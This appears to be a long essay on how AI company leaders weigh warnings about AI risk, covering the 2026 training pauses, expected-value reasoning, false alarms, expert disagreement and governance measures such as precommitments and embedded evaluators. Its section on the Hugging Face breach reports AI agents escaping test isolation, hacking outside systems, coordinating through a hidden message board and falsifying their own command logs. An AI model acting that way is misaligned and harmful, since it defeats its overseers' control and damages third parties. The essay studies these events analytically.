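| Late August | Anthropic | Paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
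| 28 September | OpenAI | Halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

These were real changes in plans, so they count as responses. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". But the first four actions followed trouble with the companies' own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connects Anthropic's summer pause with two incidents, including one where a model took unauthorised actions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that stops after an accident may just be repairing a fault.

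Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a company can act on a warning alone, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company postponed pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by then. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work. The reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay, because the staff could stay in their new jobs after training begins.

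Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It is a meaningful share of the American lead of 6 to 12 months, which four to nine such delays would use up. It is small compared with Anthropic's own acceleration. If the company works twice as fast as it did a year ago, it would still do about 1.8 times as much in a year as before, even if the delay stopped all its progress for six weeks. Munster had expected the industry to slow by 2.5%, from 200 miles an hour to 195. Six weeks is about 11.5% of a year, so Anthropic slowed more than he expected of the industry, although pretraining is only part of its work and the rest could continue.

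Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Society could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control of the future.

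They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI said it would publish its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, A and B would have to trust each other. Competitors would also learn from the figures how capable OpenAI's models are. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, that makes a close race more dangerous unless the figures come with an enforceable limit.

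Companies have also found it hard to keep their promise of embedded evaluators. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But thezvi reports that the companies, while doing good things, aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised. He attributes this to their need to protect intellectual property and to the arrangement being expensive and annoying. Suleyman had warned in September that companies would first have to find a neutral evaluator and agree on what the job involved.

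Meanwhile, the industry kept spending. Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $145 billion in 2026, and Amazon unveiled a new AI model and a faster chip in the week that Amodei announced his delay. Spending now makes it harder to slow down later, because leaving computers idle is more expensive once a company has paid for them. But spending alone doesn't show that a company has ignored a warning, since it can use a data centre to run safety tests or serve customers with existing models.

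### Whether markets and liability are enough

Huang and Zuckerberg oppose a coordinated slowdown because they think companies already lose money by being reckless. According to The Irish Times, Huang called the choice between safety and speed a "false choice" because a company will hold a product back until it is confident customers will like it. Zuckerberg said that AI companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm, and that every lab has both the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace. If they are right, companies already face a penalty for racing, and A and B will slow down when they should, even without an agreement.

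The pauses of 2026 support them to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training their models without a law or treaty requiring it, and Anthropic's delay didn't ruin its share price. Huang also worries, sensibly, that talk of doomsday could help AI companies escape the laws that already apply to them. Amodei agrees that new rules shouldn't weaken liability.

He replies that liability isn't enough alone and that AI also needs regulation, and thezvi quotes this with approval. (The section "Governance that does not depend on leaders being convinced" covers his proposal.) One reason is that a company can pay only what it has. The damage that Amodei fears from a botnet would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, while Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the largest on record, raised $81 billion. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs it nothing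 extra. Another reason is that no court could award damages after the worst outcomes that he and Hubinger have in mind.

Customers can't reward safety they can't see, either. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Until then, no customer could have switched to a safer product in response to the break-ins. The victims of such tests may not be customers, so a company can harm them without losing sales.

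Huang's argument works best for ordinary defects in products that people have bought. If a chatbot gives customers bad financial advice, they can complain, leave or sue. Even for more serious dangers, he advised a company whose product isn't going to be safe to "take a pause and make sure you get it right". Amodei would presumably agree, but Huang expects each company to recognise by itself when it needs to pause, and to do so while its competitors carry on.

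## When doubting a warning is reasonable, and what persuades

A chief executive who hears a warning and carries on may have thought it through and decided that acting isn't worthwhile. That could be sensible if he thinks the danger is very unlikely, or that he could do little to reduce it. He may also have reason to distrust the people giving the warning, since some have raised false alarms before and some would profit if he believed them.

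### A rule for deciding whether to act

One way to judge a warning is to compare the harm that action would prevent, on average, with what the action would cost. By this rule, someone should act if

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, e is the share of it that the action would prevent, H is its size and C is the cost of acting. (The model in "Avoiding unwelcome information" used the same letters, but H there covered only the leader's own losses. Here it covers everyone's.)

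Suppose the harm would be 1,000, and an action that costs 2 would prevent a tenth of it. If the harm has a 1% probability, acting saves 1 on average, which is less than it costs. If the probability is 3%, acting saves 3 on average, so it is worthwhile. The break-even point is 2%, so if two honest people agree about everything else but one estimates 1% and the other 3%, only the second should act. It would be hard to prove either wrong, because both are guessing about something that has never happened.

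They could also disagree about the other numbers.

| Position | p | e | H | Average saving | C | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the danger | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Takes the danger more seriously | 3% | 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Doubts the remedy | 3% | 5% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Thinks the remedy is expensive | 3% | 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Doubts the danger but thinks it would be larger | 1% | 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 2 | Yes |

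People who warn about AI usually argue that the danger is likely and large. That won't persuade leaders to act if they already agree but think the remedy is useless.

The rule also assumes that a leader must act now or never, when he can often wait for better evidence. Suppose he puts the danger at 3% and expects to find out for certain whether it is real before any harm is done. Acting now would prevent 10% of the harm, so it is worth 3% of 100, minus 2 for the remedy, or 1. If he waits and acts only if the danger is real, he might prevent just 8% of the harm. Waiting is then worth 3% of (80 − 2), or about 2.3. It is the better choice mostly because he probably won't have to pay for the remedy at all. If late action would prevent only 2% of the harm, waiting is worth about 0.5 and he should act now. The two choices are equally good when late action would prevent about 3.5% of the harm.

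Much of the old argument about AI depends on this calculation. Rohin Shah had a good reason to wait, because he expected AI to fail in small ways before it failed catastrophically. Norbert Wiener had a good reason to act earlier, since he thought people would understand a fast machine only after it had done its damage.

The rule becomes less useful when H is enormous. If someone values the survival of humanity at a trillion, then almost any probability above zero justifies almost any precaution, including precautions against dangers that nobody has evidence for. A leader can reasonably ask for evidence that the probability isn't made up, and should also count the harm that precautions do.

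Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasise that harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it, because it restricts people without clear evidence that the feared harm will happen. In one of their examples, the American government restricted the export of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and even began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Few people in the government at the time would have included those uses under C.

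### False alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now use far more capable models.

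This was a fairly modest warning, since OpenAI called its decision an experiment and didn't predict a disaster. But an executive who remembers it has some reason to doubt an AI company that says its latest model is too dangerous to release.

The more confident a false alarm was, the more it should count against the next warning. If a person gives ten unrelated warnings and puts each danger at 3%, there is a 74% chance that none of them comes true, so ten false alarms would be quite normal. If the person had put each danger at 50%, ten false alarms would happen only about once in a thousand times, and listeners should stop paying attention. People who warn about AI often give no probability at all, which makes their record hard to judge.

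Some of the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places that had recently had a higher rate of false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that people had stopped taking cover, although Simmons and Sutter had no record of what people did when warned.

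Surveys have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. These residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and those in counties with many false alarms didn't seem to know that false alarms were common there.

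These findings don't fit AI well. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and taking cover takes a few minutes. Nobody can call a ten-year warning about AI false until ten years have passed, and a company that acts on it may give up billions. Leaders therefore have more reason to want a good track record from people who warn about AI than from weather forecasters, but they are much less likely to find one.

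### Experts who disagree

Experts disagree too widely to settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their guesses of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for calculating this probability, so each guess reflects a person's own view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope. In the example above, LeCun should pay nothing for the remedy and Hinton should pay up to 50. Averaging the guesses doesn't help much, because the average depends on whom the leader asks.

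It may help more to find out what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. It used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into types, such as current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if an optimist and a pessimist settled everything else.

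On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that 82% reached contradictory conclusions.

| Type of premise | Share of what the two sides said | Share of their root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagreed most about causes and forecasts, although they discussed facts more than anything else. LeCun, for instance, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block harmful systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep modifying themselves and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential mistake. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they mainly disagree about how likely the harm is and how much of it people can prevent.

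The method has weaknesses. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and for 76% of the conclusions the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unsaid. Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about what the speakers privately believe. But their results suggest that a leader can reject a warning without caring less about the people it concerns.

Doubters may also know less about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Only 21% said they knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves. Those who knew more were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping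 control of AI as it becomes more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field thinks some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That is plausible, but people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about the dangers and learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the AI safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme where he was doing the study.

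Field found that 43% of participants thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. These views are compatible under the decision rule, because a person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still think preventing it is worth some effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made perhaps the most developed case for doubt, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think controlling it doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because each stage between a new method and its everyday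 use can only happen so fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology, by aggravating familiar problems such as inequality. In terms of the rule, they think the probability of losing control is low and the harm from drastic action is high. They prefer measures that would help in either case, such as research that reduces the uncertainty.

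The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress, and that people can keep it safe by controlling it even if it doesn't share their goals. The disputed claims are again mostly forecasts and claims about causes. A slow spread through the economy is also less reassuring about misuse or an AI escaping than about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

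### People who stand to gain

When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, several people questioned his motives before they questioned his argument. The reporters Huang and Isaac wrote that Trump's adviser David Sacks told supporters of a slowdown to "stop pretending" they were acting purely out of altruism. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name" because it asked governments to bend competition rules for the leading companies. The investor Bill Gurley objected that Anthropic was too close to the evaluators it had suggested.

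Even before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said that AI companies were emphasising security because they planned to sell security products. Nikesh Arora, who called the campaign a "ninja move", added that coordination could lead to fragmented regulation, higher costs and an advantage for open-source AI, as Asianet Newsable reported. If he is right about open source, the campaign could hurt the companies behind it.

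A listener should give less weight to a warning from someone who stands to gain from it, and can work out how much less. Suppose a chief executive thinks that a danger has a 1% probability. A disinterested expert would have a 90% chance of warning him if the danger were real and a 10% chance if it weren't, so hearing the expert's warning should raise his estimate to about 8%. A rival who wants to slow everyone else down might have a 90% chance of warning him if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't, so the rival's warning should raise his estimate only to about 1.5%. If acting is worthwhile only when the probability is above 2%, he should act on the expert's warning but not on the rival's.

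This discount applies only to a person's word. If the rival publishes test results that others can check, his motives no longer matter much.

The claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell products also fits poorly with what most of the industry's leaders have said. If talk of extinction were good for business, the largest technology companies should have joined in. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg said that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. In 2023, Satya Nadella told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people, and Huang told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

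Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no product then, so the statement is hard to explain as advertising for one. In 2023, with a valuable company to run, he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A cynic could say that OpenAI began as a safety organisation and attracted money and staff partly through such fears, then played them down once it had something to sell. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on AI companies. Their opposition is surprising if they were using fear to get themselves regulated, although they might just have wanted different rules.

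All this makes it less likely that the worry was invented for marketing, but a particular proposal could still serve its proposer's interests. Jack Dorsey, who supports independent evaluation but not limits negotiated by the leading companies, wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". He objects to the remedy, and a leader could agree with him while believing everything Amodei said about the danger. Answering Dorsey means changing the remedy, for instance by giving smaller companies a say in the limits.

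### How the boardroom's replies have held up

The executives who heard Mustafa Suleyman's warning about jobs asked why economic indicators showed no sign of it. More than a decade later, most indicators still show no sign of it. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers, agrees with them that AI is affecting work slowly. Thompson noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

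The clearest sign of trouble has been among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used ADP payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The result held when the researchers excluded technology firms, which had hired too many people during the pandemic and then shed them.

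Recent graduates had been struggling too. In early 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their unemployment rate at 5.8%, compared with around 4% for all workers. But they had fallen behind before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't be the whole reason.

Suleyman didn't say that any of this would happen by 2026. He was talking about the next few decades.

| Reply in the boardroom | What people can judge now | What they can't judge yet |
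|---|---|---|
| Economic indicators show no sign of it | Largely right about total unemployment, less so about young people in exposed jobs | Whether the losses among the young spread to everyone else |
| AI will create new demand and new jobs | There has been no general shortage of work | Whether AI eventually does most of the new jobs as well |
| AI will make people more productive | It probably has for some tasks | Whether employers will still need the people |
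| The risks aren't too bad | AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, though with limited damage | How much damage more capable agents could do |

The executives' doubts have held up well on jobs so far, but less well on the other risks. Suleyman's talk also mentioned new kinds of cyberweapon, which sounded more speculative than unemployment at the time but arrived sooner.

Suleyman's forecast about work is still hard to test because he gave no date by which it would have failed. "The next few decades" could run to the 2040s, and supporters can always answer critics by saying that the losses are still to come. In the podcast study, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements about AI and employment, a larger share than in the argument about extinction. Suleyman's forecast would be useful if he specified, for example, what share of people in their twenties should have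 work in exposed jobs by 2030 if he is right.

### What changes minds

Warnings sometimes fail because they are badly suited to the audience. In early 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. According to Field, Gates concluded that machine learning researchers prefer material written by other machine learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because the experts judged the arguments when models were much weaker. But they produced a useful list of objections, and Field turned nine of the most common into statements for his survey.

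Field then tested whether reading could change people's answers. His participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. One passage was by Stuart Russell, and another came from Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*. A third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction.

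The participants liked Russell's passage best, but no passage clearly changed anyone's views. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. One participant complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to people who "extrapolate naively from a graph", an objection that anyone warning about the pace of AI could face.

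Explaining the arguments to people made little difference, which counts somewhat against Field's idea that unfamiliarity explains the scepticism. But five minutes' reading was unlikely to change many experts' minds. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so each of the four passages probably had about 20 readers, too few to detect a small effect.

Psychologists have much more evidence about frightening messages on other subjects. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. Messages meant to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening people backfired. Other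 psychologists, including Gerjo Kok, think this conclusion is too generous and that fear can make people defensive when they don't feel able to protect themselves.

Both sides agree that a warning works better when it comes with a feasible remedy. This can be rational, because a better remedy raises the share of the harm that action would prevent. Under the decision rule, a leader who puts the danger at 3% should do nothing if the remedy would prevent 5% of the harm but act if it would prevent 10%, even though their estimate of the danger is the same. The patients who were keener to take a genetic test when the condition was treatable were probably reasoning in much the same way.

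Most of the research on fear covers topics like smoking and vaccination, where the person who hears the message can do what it recommends. A chief executive can't slow a whole industry alone, so a feasible remedy might be one that their own company could adopt next month, such as testing its agents on computers with no route to the internet.

Suleyman's advice about persuasion comes from years of failing at it. In the podcast interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he recommended talking about misuse. National security officials, whom he found "much more sober" than people in Silicon Valley, already think about hostile groups and threats to the state, so they readily understand that such groups could use AI. He advised against bringing up superintelligence because people in policy circles heard about it and decided that the subject was speculative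 and not for them. Many who barely knew what artificial general intelligence meant had heard of the thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips, and he said to stop talking about it.

This agrees with some of the polling from 2026. Most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own, but even more worry that people will use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported another poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, a more exotic danger.

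Suleyman's advice may persuade people of a different warning. Someone who worries about terrorists using AI will want to control who gets access to it, but may see no problem with a company training a very capable model and keeping it to itself. Suleyman said roughly the same in that interview when he defended his own company's plans. His advice is good for anyone who wants controls on access, but it wouldn't have prepared a listener for July 2026, when the agents that attacked another company were still inside the company that made them and nobody had asked them to do it.

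### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to ConsumerAffairs, independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents were involved and communicated through a hidden message board.

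Some of the agents' behavior resembled scenarios that critics had dismissed as science fiction. Platformer reported that the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described agents that volunteered to end their runs early for the good of the group, and agents that falsified records of the commands they had run. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) adds that two later generations of agents took over the work and operated undetected for weeks.

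Several people who had resisted arguments about loss of control changed their minds after the attack. In 2023, Suleyman called the idea that a model would deceive people and escape "a distraction". In September 2026, he said fears of losing control were real, and pointed to agents that had escaped their test environments, hacked protected systems and altered their own logs. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

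The most informative change of mind comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who had set out their doubts in detail. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they list what they had got wrong. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity, because its abilities are so uneven.

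They kept their general view. They think known methods of control would have prevented the breach, although more capable agents will need better ones. They also argue that the breach supports their expectation of gradual change, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The point about hiding gives the people monitoring the agents too much credit, since OpenAI didn't notice the attack for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

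Other readers took different lessons from the same event. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while many security specialists saw a company that had neglected ordinary precautions. Some Bluesky users told Platformer's reporter that it was a marketing stunt, which is hard to believe of an attack that led to a police investigation. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) makes a more careful objection in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents weren't properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its agents were.

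Higgins is right that the first accounts were incomplete. But agents acting logically can still leave a test and get into someone else's computers, and this would be hardly less worrying if they had acted illogically.

The breach probably did more than argument to change the minds of people who already followed AI closely. Kapoor and Narayanan had known the arguments for years, so the new evidence is the most likely reason for their revisions. The breach's effect on everyone else is harder to separate from other events. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion in September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that the breach still wasn't a very big story in mid-August, when the public was mainly angry about data centres. Investigators published the alarming details at the end of that month, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Sun thinks the anger about data centres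 then combined with the new fear.

Polls taken afterwards found that the public was worried. In one, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But a single poll can't show whether people thought the same in June.

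The arguments people had already heard also affected how they understood the breach. Someone who had never heard of agents escaping human control might have taken it for an ordinary hack, as many security specialists did. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats it as an early sign of catastrophe, but acknowledges that the similar incidents discovered since then did no significant damage. The breach is therefore good evidence of how likely agents are to escape, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they would do. A chief executive who already expected agents to escape occasionally and do little harm has no strong reason to change his mind. One who had put the chance of an escape at 1% because he assumed companies would take basic precautions should now raise that estimate, and in the example at the start of this section, he ought to act once it passes 2%.

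## Governance that does not depend on leaders being convinced

Some chief executives will still doubt the danger after a breach, and others will accept it but wait for rivals to act first. Laws and contracts can make a company test its models, report what it finds or stop training, whatever its chief executive thinks. Which of these measures helps depends on why the warning failed.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

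| Why the warning fails | Remedy | Who learns what | Who must then act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader misjudges growth | Required measurement | Directors and officials learn how fast capabilities have grown | The board, by planning for more growth | The company picks a flattering measure |
| The leader avoids bad news | Outside assessors | Assessors see tests and training records, and the public sees their report | The company, or a regulator if it doesn't | Assessors see too little or grow too close to the company |
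| Colleagues soften or withhold bad news | Protected reporting | An official or director hears directly from an engineer | Whoever receives the report | The law protects too few people, or nobody follows up |
| Leaders agree but fear their rivals | Binding common rules | Each company learns that its rivals face the same limits | A regulator that can check and punish | The regulator is weak, or rivals abroad carry on |

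Required measurement is the mildest of the four approaches. A law could require every frontier developer to run the same tests each quarter, and require its directors to write down their forecasts before they see the results. A director who expected a time horizon of 6 hours and then saw 12 would learn both what the model can do and how far she had underestimated it.

In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Suleyman put "scale audits" first among the voluntary commitments he thought should become law. These audits would require each company to disclose the size of its latest model. In November 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft published perplexity figures for their models on the same day, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, though no law required it. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that perplexity wasn't enough by itself.

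### Promises made in advance

A company can also make a precommitment, which sets out in advance what it will do if its models cross a stated threshold. Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and committed Anthropic to testing its models for them. If a model had one of these capabilities, the company needed to have certain safeguards in place before going further, and it promised to pause if they weren't ready.

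People who write a safety rule before a model is tested can't bend it to fit the results, and following the rule doesn't require anyone to be frightened by them. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. Critics of a warning usually demand much stronger evidence before acting.

But a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

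Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were advancing rapidly. The company also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it couldn't reach the highest levels of security without help from governments.

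Critics took Anthropic's change as proof that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so hurts them. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Space shuttle engineers had the same problem when they kept raising the amount of seal damage they would accept, although Anthropic at least announced what it was doing.

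A company's promise to pause AI development may last only while breaking it would cost more than pausing. Suppose that a pause would cost a young company $100 million, and that breaking its promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. It will keep the promise. If the company grows until a pause would cost $10 billion, it will break the promise, even if everyone there worries about AI as much as before. A law requiring the pause can prevent this by making it more expensive not to pause.

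The new condition also means that three companies within a few months of one another could all adopt Anthropic's policy without any of them having to pause, because none would have a significant lead. Anthropic did delay its next model that November, but it did so voluntarily.

The risk reports that partly replaced the pledge have had at least one serious outside review. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI research and found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Outsiders can expose a weak argument, as this review did, but Anthropic remained free to decide what to do about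 it.

Even a law requiring companies to write safety frameworks and risk reports may not achieve much. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy, and he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly when it was about to go on sale. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on things a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring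 covers every place where the model runs.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that they report incidents and assess both the models and how companies train them. The Indian Express quoted him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Their presence should make it harder for a leader to avoid bad news or to claim later that nobody could have known, though he could still refuse to read their report.

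Anthropic admitted six METR employees in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The two arrangements whose terms are best known differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
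| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can dispute a redaction in public | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

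METR can't see customers' data, legal advice or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. METR also works at OpenAI.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have done it during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits an essential part of the deal. The other projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, sets out a six-week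 review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

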